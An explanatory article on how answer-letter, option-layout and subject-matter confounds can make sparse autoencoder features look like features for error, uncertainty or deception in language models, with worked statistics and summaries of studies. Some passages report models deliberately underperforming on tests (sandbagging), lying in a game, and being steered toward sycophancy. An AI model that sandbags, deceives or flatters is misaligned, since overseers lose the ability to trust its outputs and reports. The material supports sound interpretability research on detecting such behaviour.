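# Answer-letter and subject-matter confounds in sparse autoencoder features used to interpret model behaviour

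## Sparse autoencoders, multiple-choice tests and the features said to explain a behaviour

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split a language model's internal activity into simpler parts, called features. Each feature is active on only some pieces of text, and many seem to respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or apostrophes. SAEs are a common tool in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. To explain behaviour with an SAE, researchers collect cases in which a model deceives, hesitates or reasons, look for features that are more active in those cases than in others, and give those features a collective name such as "deception" or "uncertainty".

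A feature's name is reliable only if the comparison used to choose it is sound. Suppose features are named "uncertainty" because they are more active when a model hesitates than when it doesn't. If the cases of hesitation include more questions about law, or more questions that the model answers with "A", features for law or the letter A can be given that name too, although they have nothing to do with uncertainty. The risk is greatest when examples of the behaviour come from multiple-choice tests, because these tests use answer letters and cover school subjects.

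### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that holds what the model has computed so far about that token and its context. Researchers mostly apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the residual stream, the running version of this list to which each layer adds its results.

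Reading an activation one neuron at a time reveals little about what it represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. An activation is then roughly a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property on that token. The SAE has to recover the directions from these sums. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and studied a set of 4,096 features most closely.

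An SAE has two halves. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, a study of SAE features and multiple-choice errors, write the first half, the encoder, as

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here x is the activation and z is a much longer list with one number per feature. W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, the b terms are learned offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

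x̂ = b_dec + W_dec z

Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

L = ||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Shu, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that without this weight an SAE could reproduce its training data without separating anything, while a very high λ forces so many features to zero that information is lost. The TopK variant in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations, setting the rest to zero. Researchers still use TopK to compare behaviours, for instance in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*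 (2026).

Neither term of the loss has anything to do with meaning or behaviour. A direction for the letter A earns its place in the dictionary in the same way as a direction for irony would, by helping to rebuild activations at a low cost. (Which directions are worth having also depends on the text that supplied the activations.)

### How a feature gets its label

Training a sparse autoencoder produces a numbered list of features. To label one, such as feature 5,665, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, collects the passages where the feature is most active, and asks a person or another language model what those passages have in common.

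Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, automated this labelling with GPT-4 and added a check. A language model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They printed the results for the first five features of an early layer, in the arbitrary order of the dictionary. The labels were for parts of personal names (score 0.33), the number 5 (0.57), "actions performed by a subject or object" (−0.11, so no predictive value), the letter W and words beginning with it (0.55), and legal terms and court cases (0.19). These five features therefore included one for a letter and one for a subject, without being selected for either, though features in early layers tend to track the specific words in a text.

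Later protocols give the labelling model more information. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supplies ten documents on which the feature is active and ten on which it is not. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which follows the SAEBench benchmark, the model has to pick out the activating passages from a held-out mixture. The labels are still guesses from extreme cases, and some are much better than others. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the most strongly activating passages are often near-copies of one another. This pushes the labelling model towards whatever literal pattern they share, so the project also shows it the output words that the feature makes more or less likely and lets it answer "uninterpretable".

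### From a behaviour to a named group

The first step in linking a behaviour to a group of features is to build a contrast set, which consists of two groups of texts, one with the behaviour and one without. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, sampled 1,000 texts from a collection of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 from general web text, and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares twenty introspective prompts, such as asking a model what fascinates it, with twenty requests about subjects such as recipes and car mechanics.

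A feature has a separate activation on every token, so the researcher has to combine these into one number per text, which is called pooling. Maximum pooling takes the highest activation in the text, and mean pooling takes the average. If a feature reaches 8 on one token out of forty and is zero elsewhere, it scores 8 by the maximum and 0.2 by the mean. Ma and colleagues chose the maximum because it depends less on text length and repetition. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also use it, over a chosen part of the prompt such as the question or the block of options. However, with maximum pooling a single word can give a whole text a high score.

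With one number per text, the researcher can rank the features by how far the two groups differ. The usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (ā₁ − ā₀) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

The subscript 1 marks the group with the behaviour and 0 the group without it. Here ā is a group's average pooled activation, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations within the groups, and n is the number of texts. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

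An alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the behaviour has a higher activation than a randomly chosen text without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest d in each setting. The average d in these lists ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across the main models, layers and datasets. In one setting, they ranked features by AUROC instead, and the top 100 had an average AUROC of 0.667. These features do separate texts with reasoning from texts without it, but imperfectly, since a text without reasoning would still score higher about one time in three.

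The researcher then reads the labels of the top-ranked features, groups those that look related (by eye, or with a clustering algorithm as in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026)) and names the group. Some studies name features almost directly from the ranking. For example, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) takes the two features in each layer whose activations differ most between truthful and deceptive prompts, and describes a small set of such features as "deception-associated".

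Cohen's d and AUROC measure how far apart two groups are but don't show why they differ, so Ma and colleagues treat a feature found with these measures as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested.

### Why multiple-choice questions are popular

A multiple-choice question has a correct option, called the gold answer, and plausible wrong ones, called distractors. The format dominates language model testing. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, count it in 71% of the tasks OpenAI reported for GPT-4 and 79% of those on a well-known public leaderboard for open models. They think this is far too much because users seldom ask models to do such tasks.

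Cloze scoring, an older method for multiple-choice tests, does not use answer letters. The researcher appends each option to the question separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options cannot matter under this method, because they never appear together in the prompt. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argued for showing all the options together and asking for the letter, and this became standard practice.

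For interpretability the lettered format is very convenient, because the whole answer is one token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. After the word "Answer:" the researcher reads off the logits for A, B, C and D and converts them into probabilities:

p(ℓ) = exp(g_ℓ) / Σₖ exp(g_k)

where g_ℓ is the logit of letter ℓ and the sum runs over the available letters. Nobody has to grade an essay. The same logits also give the margin, the score of the correct letter minus that of the strongest wrong one. If the correct letter has 4.0 and its nearest rival 3.2, the margin is 0.8; a negative margin means a wrong answer.

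Multiple-choice tests make contrast sets easy to build. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compare wrong answers with right ones, margins of at most 0.5 with margins of at least 2, and confident errors (at least 0.70 probability on a wrong letter) with confident correct answers. They did this over almost 1.5 million prompts from eight datasets. A researcher could easily label a feature "uncertainty" because it stands out in the low-margin group, or "misconception" because it stands out among the confident errors.

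Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, point out that the multiple-choice format adds a task, because the model has to work out which option is right and then produce the symbol attached to it. A wrong answer can come from either step. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) also notes that a first token of "A" may be the first word of a sentence rather than an answer.

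### One question in two orders

Take a simple biology question: which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? Here it is with its options in two orders.

| Answer letter | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| A | oxygen | carbon dioxide |
| B | nitrogen | oxygen |
| C | carbon dioxide | hydrogen |
| D | hydrogen | nitrogen |
| Gold letter | C | A |

This is an option permutation. The gold letter has moved from C to A, and the correct option from third place to first. The question, its subject, the four option texts and the correct answer, carbon dioxide, have not changed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues run every question in its original order and in three further permutations of this sort. Letter and place move together in this example, but Wong and colleagues also shuffle the letters while leaving the option texts where they are, which separates the two.

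Suppose a researcher looks for features for error by comparing 100 questions that a model got wrong with 100 that it got right, and the model tends to answer "A" when it is uncertain, so that it answered "A" on 60 of the wrong ones and only 25 of the right ones. (The numbers are invented, but Wong and colleagues cite several studies that found models biased towards particular letters.) A feature whose activation is 1 whenever the model is about to answer "A" and 0 otherwise would average 0.60 on the wrong questions and 0.25 on the right ones. That gives a Cohen's d of about 0.75 and, with ties counted as half, an AUROC of 0.675. A d of that size is within the range of averages that Ma and colleagues found for their top-100 lists, so judged by these statistics alone, the feature would look like a plausible candidate even though it only registers the answer letter.

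The answer letter is a confound here because it differs between the two groups and can by itself produce the difference that the researcher attributes to the behaviour. Subject matter can also be a confound. If the wrong answers include many law questions and the right ones many biology questions, a feature for legal terms will also rise in the ranking. Reordering the options can expose the letter feature, because its activation follows the letter when the order changes, but it can't expose the legal feature, because the subject of each question stays the same.

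If the researcher then puts both features into a semantic cluster, a group of features under one name, and calls it "error" or "uncertainty", the cluster is contaminated. Anywhere from almost none to most of its features may still track the behaviour.

The answer-A feature needs to be removed from the group because no new label would make it evidence about uncertainty. But a feature can also respond consistently to something real and have a label that is too broad. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" while models lied in a game. Most of them stayed inactive through most of the lies; the one that reliably became active had a label about secrecy in interactions. A reader who took the deception labels to mean that the model itself was deceiving would have missed nearly all of the lying. The inactive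 features plausibly respond to text about deception, such as a novel with a traitor in it, and if so, they need narrower labels.

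## How features for answer letters enter the comparison

Features for answer letters, like the one in the biology example, are probably common. A model that answers a lettered question has to represent the letter strongly enough to make it the next token, and an SAE that didn't capture this would reconstruct the activations badly. Whether such a feature enters a comparison depends on where in the prompt the researcher reads the activations and whether the two groups of texts have the same mix of letters.

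### From the chosen option to its letter

Wong and colleagues looked for the point at which the answer letter appears in two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using four-option school science questions. They mainly used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one property from a model's activations. One probe predicted the winning option from activations either at the line break after the last option or at the tokens of the closing cue, "Answer: (". At the line break, it succeeded in the middle layers, before the model had reached the cue. At the cue, it performed poorly until the late layers, then improved sharply.

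Wong and colleagues tested whether the probes were detecting the winning option's position in the list or its letter by rerunning them, without retraining, on prompts with only the letters shuffled. The probe at the line break failed to predict the new letter in every layer, while the probes at the cue predicted it almost perfectly in the late layers. The line-break probe predicted the winning option's position well in the middle layers, but the probes near the answer failed to predict it. The models apparently select an option first and find its letter later, a step researchers call symbol binding.

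A probe can read information that the model never uses, so they also tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how far the second run's output shifts toward the first's. They copied only the part of the activations that the winner probe reads. At the line break, this had almost no effect on the answer. At the opening bracket, the last token before the answer, it restored the letter from the original run, with an even higher logit than before.

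Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied the later step more closely in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They wrote versions of each question with the correct option under different letters, then replaced the last token's activation in one run with that from another, one layer at a time. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the predicted letter switched at layer 24. They traced the switch to a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The letter's score then rose most at layers 26 and 29. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer contributed noticeably to any answer letter, and some of these were specific to particular letters, so an SAE could easily learn a direction for A alone.

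Changing the labels may not remove these directions. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. Olmo switched to the right symbols only at layer 29. An SAE on an earlier layer might therefore show an active feature for "A" on a question that has no option A.

However, the early choice of an option can't be the whole explanation. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a blog post about Llama 3 models, put the options before the question, so a model couldn't identify the correct one while processing them. Some of the models still answered more than 90% of certain question sets correctly, and they relied on nearly the same attention heads as with the usual order. In these prompts, the model has to choose late, close to the point where it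 produces the letter.

### Favoured letters

A letter feature doesn't distort the comparison if both groups have the same mix of letters, but models tend to choose some letters more than others. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024) tested 20 models on three benchmarks and attributed most of this tendency to token bias, meaning that a model gives certain letters more probability whatever the options are. The letter chosen too often isn't always A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoid D, although this test couldn't show whether the cause was the letter or the last position.

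Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, changed only the symbols labelling the answer options. On a reading test for middle-school students, Mistral-7B scored 80.4% with A to D and 54.5% with the Roman numerals i to iv. This was the largest gap they found; the average was about 10 percentage points. Larger models did better but still showed the bias. Yang and colleagues traced it to a small set of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, that attend almost entirely to the option symbols. Switching off these heads improved accuracy slightly.

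*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that when a model's answers change with the order of the options, they lean towards the letters the model already favours. On four-option questions, the median cosine similarity between the pattern of these answers and the model's letter preferences was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. It fell to −0.10 when the preferences were assigned to the wrong letters. The favoured letters therefore tend to be concentrated among questions on which the model's answers are unstable. This is a problem for studies of uncertainty, because these questions go into the "uncertainty" group.

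A test with equal numbers of each gold letter doesn't prevent this. Imagine 400 questions, 100 for each gold letter. A model knows half the answers for each letter and guesses the rest, choosing A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time. It will get 250 questions right and 150 wrong. It answers "A" on 40% of the questions it gets wrong (60 of 150) but only 28% of those it gets right (70 of 250), so a feature for answering "A" looks like a feature for error. In contrast, A is the gold letter for only 20% of the questions it gets wrong and 28% of those it gets right, because guessing "A" is more often correct when A is the gold letter.

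Many tests don't spread correct answers evenly across the letters, especially if a language model wrote them. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, and almost every model put it at D too rarely. If a researcher takes examples of a behaviour from one generated test and controls from another, the mix of correct letters may differ between the two sets before any model has answered a question.

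### Why the last prompt token is the most exposed

In a left-to-right language model, later tokens can't affect activations on earlier ones. The question usually comes before the options in the prompt, so activations on the question are the same however the options are ordered. A feature measured there can still track the subject, but it can't depend on the order of the options or the letter of the correct one.

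Activations in the block of options already carry a signal for the correct option that is partly tied to its letter. Wong and colleagues found a direction at the line break after each option that indicates whether the option is correct. They copied the value along this direction between two prompts in which the correct option had different letters. Copying between options with the same letter restored 87% of the original effect on the answer's logit in Llama and 45% in Qwen, while copying between options with the same content restored almost nothing.

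The last prompt token is the most exposed to answer-letter features. Within one prompt template it is always the same token, such as a colon or an opening bracket, so its activations differ between questions only because of the information the model has brought there. In the late layers, much of this information concerns the letter the model is about to produce. Researchers still have good reasons to use this token, since it needs no pooling, is easy to find in every prompt, and is where the model makes its answer available.

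Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, a method for finding features linked to false answers, and applied it at the last prompt token. Of the features that its error classifier used, 95.5% failed their screen for artifacts. The screen covers prompt templates, option order and text content as well as answer letters, so letters alone may account for a much smaller share. But the method first selects features whose decoder directions shift the margin between answer letters, which favours features that promote letters.

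### Four kinds of feature

"Letter feature" can refer to several kinds of feature, and other features respond to the multiple-choice format itself. The table uses the earlier biology question about photosynthesis, where carbon dioxide is option C in the first ordering of the options and option A in the second. It assumes an ideal feature of each kind, a model that answers correctly, and maximum pooling over the whole prompt.

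| What the feature tracks | Where it is active | First order (answer C) | Second order (answer A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "A" | On the label of option A | Active | Active |
| "A" as the coming answer | On the last prompt token | Inactive | Active |
| Multiple-choice layout | On the list of options | Active | Active |
| Completion of a correct option | At the end of "carbon dioxide" | Active | Active |

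Only the feature for the upcoming answer changes between the two orders. A feature for the token "A" responds to the label, which every question has, so it can't separate two groups of complete prompts. It can separate them if the pooled text also includes the model's reply, because some texts then contain another "A" and others don't.

Layout features matter when the groups contain different formats. In their paper on *IRDS*, a method for choosing maths problems to train a model on, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a feature in an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B, feature 992, that responds to questions with five options. They class it as a format feature. In Qwen3-4B, they sorted features into 256 clusters and looked for combinations of clusters that stand out on problems the model fails. At one end of the leading combination was a cluster for the layout of contest questions with five lettered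 options. Two problems at that end had almost the same score (0.919 and 0.907), and the model failed both in all eight attempts, but one was about sums of digits and the other about probability.

Li and colleagues recognised the cluster as a template, but another researcher could have called it "difficult mathematics". They also found that surface properties, including the multiple-choice format, did little to predict which problems their method selected, although layout dominated one end of one direction.

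Combining several tests is likely to cause the same problem. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used eight datasets with between two and thirteen options per question. Guessing succeeds half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five, so a feature for five-option questions could be more active among wrong answers just because those questions are harder to guess.

A feature for completing a correct option is closer to what a researcher might want to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, lists a possible example, feature 310, labelled "Key terms that complete correct multiple choice answers". The feature appears in the table for Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses used as control text, so it may respond to something broader than exam questions.

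If the label is roughly right, this feature would help researchers study correctness but would mislead them about intentions. It would be less active in the replies of a model that answers badly on purpose, because those replies contain fewer correct answers, but the same would happen with a model that didn't know the answers. A researcher would have to compare deliberate errors with honest ones before calling it a feature for deliberate underperformance.

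### How large a difference letters can make

Suppose that a researcher has 500 examples of a behaviour and 500 controls. The model answers "A" in 70% of the examples and 40% of the controls, and a feature has the value 1 when the answer is "A" and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.70 in one group and 0.40 in the other, a difference of 0.30. For a feature that is always 0 or 1, the variance within a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones. Cohen's d is therefore

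d = 0.30 / √[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 2] ≈ 0.63

This is between a medium and a large effect by the usual convention. The t statistic, which divides the difference by its standard error, is

t = d × √(n/2) = 0.63 × √250 ≈ 10

where n is the size of each group. A t of about 2 is normally enough to call a difference statistically significant. Even after a strict correction for testing 65,000 features at once, the threshold would be only about 5. The feature passes easily without having any link to the behaviour.

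More data would make this worse. With 5,000 texts in each group, d would still be 0.63, but t would rise to about 32. Even an imperfect feature, active on only 60% of the "A" answers and never on the others, would have a d of about 0.39 and a t of about 6 with the original 500 texts per group.

Balancing the answer letters across the two groups removes the difference. The examples of the behaviour include 350 "A" answers and 150 others, and the controls include 200 "A" answers and 300 others. If the researcher keeps 200 "A" answers and 150 others from each group, the feature for "A" averages 0.57 in both, and d and t fall to zero. Balancing doesn't remove the difference for a feature that follows the behaviour. If such a feature is active on 60% of the examples and 30% of the controls, regardless of letter, its difference is still 0.30.

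This discards 300 of the 1,000 texts. To keep them, the researcher can compare the groups within each letter and average the differences, which also gives zero for the letter feature. Either method has to cover every letter, because groups with equal shares of "A" could still have unequal shares of "B" and "C". If the groups are wrong and right answers, they need equal shares of both the letters the model gave and the gold letters, because the groups can differ in opposite directions on the two. These adjustments do not affect features for layout or for correct options.

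### Pairs that differ only in the letter

Another way to control a comparison is to use the same question on both sides. The researcher takes a question with two options, adds "A" as the answer in one copy and "B" in the other, and subtracts one set of activations from the other at the answer letter. The question and its subject can't confound this comparison, because both copies contain the same text up to that point. But the letter is the only difference between the copies, so features for the tokens "A" and "B" enter the comparison directly.

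Whether the letter cancels depends on how often the answer that shows the behaviour is A. As a simplification, let each activation be the sum of a part for the question, a part for the letter (e_A or e_B) and a part for the behaviour. Subtracting the copy without the behaviour from the copy with it removes the part for the question. If the behaviour's answer is A in a share p of the pairs, the average difference is

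v = s + (2p − 1)(e_A − e_B)

where s is the difference due to the behaviour. With p = 0.5 the letter term disappears. With p = 0.7 it keeps 40% of its full size. Assigning the letters at random helps but usually leaves a remainder, typically about 10% of full size with 100 pairs and 3% with 1,000. Using every question twice, with the two options exchanged, makes the balance exact.

Exactly balancing the answer letters can still fail for two reasons. First, the letter's effect may not simply add to the effects of everything else. Wong and colleagues found that activations at the first option's label differ from those at later labels, so "A" and "B" may interact with the content differently. Second, the researcher may choose features by the absolute difference in each pair. A feature for the token "A" then scores 1 on every pair, because +1 and −1 no longer cancel, and ranks at the top.

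It can be hard to tell what such a comparison has found, as an early case shows. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024) used pairs of multiple-choice answers to compute a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, in the small model Phi-3 Mini. With the vector added to its activations, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether everyone should eat candy for every meal. The researchers then approximated the vector with three SAE features. One was most active on answers, some of them incorrect. Feature 45142 seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and feature 40352 was "multiple choice-like" and became active after the answer was given.

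None of these descriptions mentions flattery. A pure layout feature should have cancelled, since both answers in a pair share the same layout. Either feature 40352 also depended on which answer was given, or its direction stood in for something else in the approximation. The post doesn't report how often the sycophantic answer had each letter, so a letter term may also remain.

Feature 45142 had some connection with correct answers. The researchers added each of the four letters in turn to questions from MMLU, a large test of academic subjects, and checked which letter made the feature most active. They report 56.1% accuracy but describe this figure in two ways. In one place it is the share of questions on which the correct letter made the feature most active, where chance is 25%. In another it is accuracy at sorting answers into correct and incorrect, where chance would be at least 50%.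 On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, features from the sycophancy vector were much worse at identifying correct answers.

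## How features for subject matter and recurring words pass for behaviour

Suppose a model answers 500 biology questions and 500 law questions, and gets 60% of the biology questions and 20% of the law questions wrong. To find features for error, a researcher balances the answer letters and then compares the 400 wrong answers with the 600 right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
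| Biology | 300 | 200 |
| Law | 100 | 400 |
| Share from biology | 75% | 33% |

Now take a feature that has the value 1 on every biology question and 0 on every law question. It is active on 75% of the wrong answers and 33% of the right ones. If the researcher draws one wrong and one right answer at random, the feature is higher on the wrong one with probability 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50, and equal on both with probability 0.42. With ties counted as half,

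AUROC = 0.50 + 0.42/2 ≈ 0.71

The feature is 1 on every biology answer and 0 on every law answer, so it can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones within either subject, and its AUROC within each is exactly 0.5. Yet its Cohen's d is about 0.91, which is higher than the average of the top-100 list in eight of the 14 main settings that Ma and colleagues studied.

The feature predicts errors on this test because the model is worse at biology, but naming it "error" would be a mistake. For a second model with the two error rates swapped, the same feature would have an AUROC of 0.29 and look like a feature for correct answers.

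### Pairs within a subject and pairs across subjects

An AUROC is an average over pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer, so it can be split according to where the pairs come from. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, does this for repeated attempts at the same maths problems, but the formula holds for any grouping:

AUROC = w × AUROC_within + (1 − w) × AUROC_across

Here w is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group. The example has 400 × 600 = 240,000 pairs. In 100,000 of them, both answers come from the same subject, and the biology feature scores 0.5 on these pairs. In the other 140,000, the subjects differ. The wrong answer is the biology one in 120,000 of those, so the feature scores 120,000 / 140,000 ≈ 0.857. The total is 0.417 × 0.5 + 0.583 × 0.857 ≈ 0.71, as before, and the excess over 0.5 comes entirely from pairs that compare biology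 with law.

A feature that does track errors can rank below the biology feature. If it is active on 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right answers in both subjects, its AUROC is 0.60 both within each subject and overall. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals when a test combines parts of unequal difficulty, and relates them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups.

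The more groups a test has, the smaller the share of pairs that fall within a group. With twenty subjects of equal size and equal error rates, only 5% of pairs come from the same subject, and when each question is its own group, almost none do. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares measures of a model's certainty with the correctness of its reasoning, and 99.05% of its pairs came from different questions. One measure, the logit gap, had an AUROC of 0.799 overall but only 0.583 for pairs from the same question.

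Bulut found a larger gap with a linear probe that uses a model's internal activations after four tokens to predict whether its attempt at a maths problem will succeed. The probe's AUROC across problems was 0.849, close to a published result that Bulut set out to reconstruct. Its AUROC within problems was 0.496, which is chance, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. The probe had apparently learned which problems were hard. A score based only on the success rate of other attempts at the same problem reached 0.873 on 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The activations did contain a little information about individual attempts, since a second probe, trained on what remained after subtracting each problem's average activation, reached 0.556 within problems after 32 tokens.

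These results are for certainty measures and probes, and SAE features may not behave in exactly the same way. But the arithmetic applies to any score, including the activation of a single feature.

Averaging over subjects can also hide a signal that exists in only one of them. A feature might be active on 60% of wrong biology answers, 30% of right biology answers and no law answers. Its AUROC is 0.65 within biology and 0.5 within law, so it helps predict errors only in biology. Such signals may be common. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect errors in maths had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC, a science question set, where probes trained on ARC itself reached 0.63 to 0.69. The paper attributes the gap to models representing errors along different directions in different domains. The maths probes may also have learned patterns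 in maths problems that don't occur in ARC.

### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

The biology feature can enter the ranking only if the SAE has learned it. Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity, the pressure to use few active features, favours properties that look the same in every text over behaviours that take many forms. Their subject is reasoning, and the stable property they have in mind is a recurring word such as "wait". They model the activation of a reasoning text as

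h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents the recurring cue, and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps, and b is its strength. The components of g lie along k − 1 further directions, v₂ to v_k, which are orthogonal to v₁ and to one another. Each component is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(k − 1), so the average squared length of g is 1 whatever the value of k.

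Ma and colleagues then assume a perfect dictionary, whose decoder directions are exactly v₁ to v_k, and look for the activations z that minimise the usual SAE loss, in which λ is the weight of the penalty on activations. Because the directions are at right angles, each activation has its own separate solution. The penalty shrinks every component by λ/2, and any component smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. The cue's activation is therefore max(a − λ/2, 0). For the varied part, their Theorem 3.1 gives an upper bound:

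E[z₂² + … + z_k²] ≤ b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The left side is the average squared size of what the SAE retains of the varied part. For fixed λ and b, u grows with the number of directions, and the bound falls exponentially in k − 1.

The cue has all its strength in one component, so it loses λ/2 only once. The varied content may be just as strong in total, but each of its many components is small, and most fall below the threshold. The next table shows the effect for a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, using the exact expression from the proof, which is tighter than the bound.

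| Directions of the varied part | Typical size of a component | Varied part retained | Cue retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | about 50% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 1% | 64% |
| 400 | 0.05 | less than 0.001% | 64% |

"Retained" refers to squared strength. With four directions, the SAE retains the two parts to a similar degree, but with a hundred it retains almost only the cue.

TopK SAEs, which have no λ, show a milder version of the effect. They keep the cue as long as it is larger than the K-th largest of the other components. Of the varied part, they keep at most a share of

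K/(k − 1) × (2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2)

With K = 10 and 1,000 directions, that is about 17%.

Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments. It assumes a perfect dictionary, which isolates the effect of sparsity but leaves out how an SAE learns its dictionary. It also describes an ideal choice of activations, which a real encoder only approximates. For mathematical convenience, it assumes that g is normally distributed.

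The last assumption, that g has no preferred direction, matters most for the interpretation because it leaves nothing in g for a single feature to represent. If changing one's mind had a stable direction in the model regardless of wording, the same mathematics would predict that the SAE keeps it, just as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore explains how a comparison could produce a long list of good candidates even if reasoning features don't exist, but it doesn't settle whether they do.

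### Inserting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for what they call a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It must stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider". Its activation must also remain stable when the wording of the reasoning changes but the logic stays the same. Choosing candidates by Cohen's d checks only the first criterion.

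For the second criterion, they used token injection. They found the tokens on which each candidate was most active in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into 500 passages of general web text. They tried eight methods. In some, they put three tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it or replaced random words with them. In others, they inserted sequences of two or three tokens, or included the words that usually come before the token. They then computed Cohen's d between the passages with and without the insertion, and classified each feature by its strongest response.

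The main experiments used two Gemma 3 models from Google, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and two collections of reasoning texts. This gave 14 settings with 100 candidates each.

| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Features per 100, range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66 | 44 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 | 12 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 | 18 |
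| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55 | 26 |

In 14 settings, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes. Across all 22 settings, including eight more with other models or other ranking measures, the range was 43% to 96%.

The headline range includes small effects. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of the candidates were fully token-driven, and the average d after insertion was below 0.3, so the strength of the result varies considerably between models. Taking the best of eight methods also makes finding an effect more likely, although with 500 passages per group, a d of 0.2 would rarely arise by chance, even in eight attempts.

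A second measurement is consistent with the insertion results. In the main settings, between 30% and 78% of the candidate features got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens, though these features may still respond to context.

### Counterexamples from a language model

A feature that doesn't respond to a few inserted words could still depend on style or sentence structure. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages on which a context-dependent feature was most active. Gemini proposed what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of text to try to prove that the feature doesn't detect reasoning.

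The first kind was text that fit the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning. It counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages. The second kind was a paraphrase of one of those passages, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind. It then gave a verdict on the feature.

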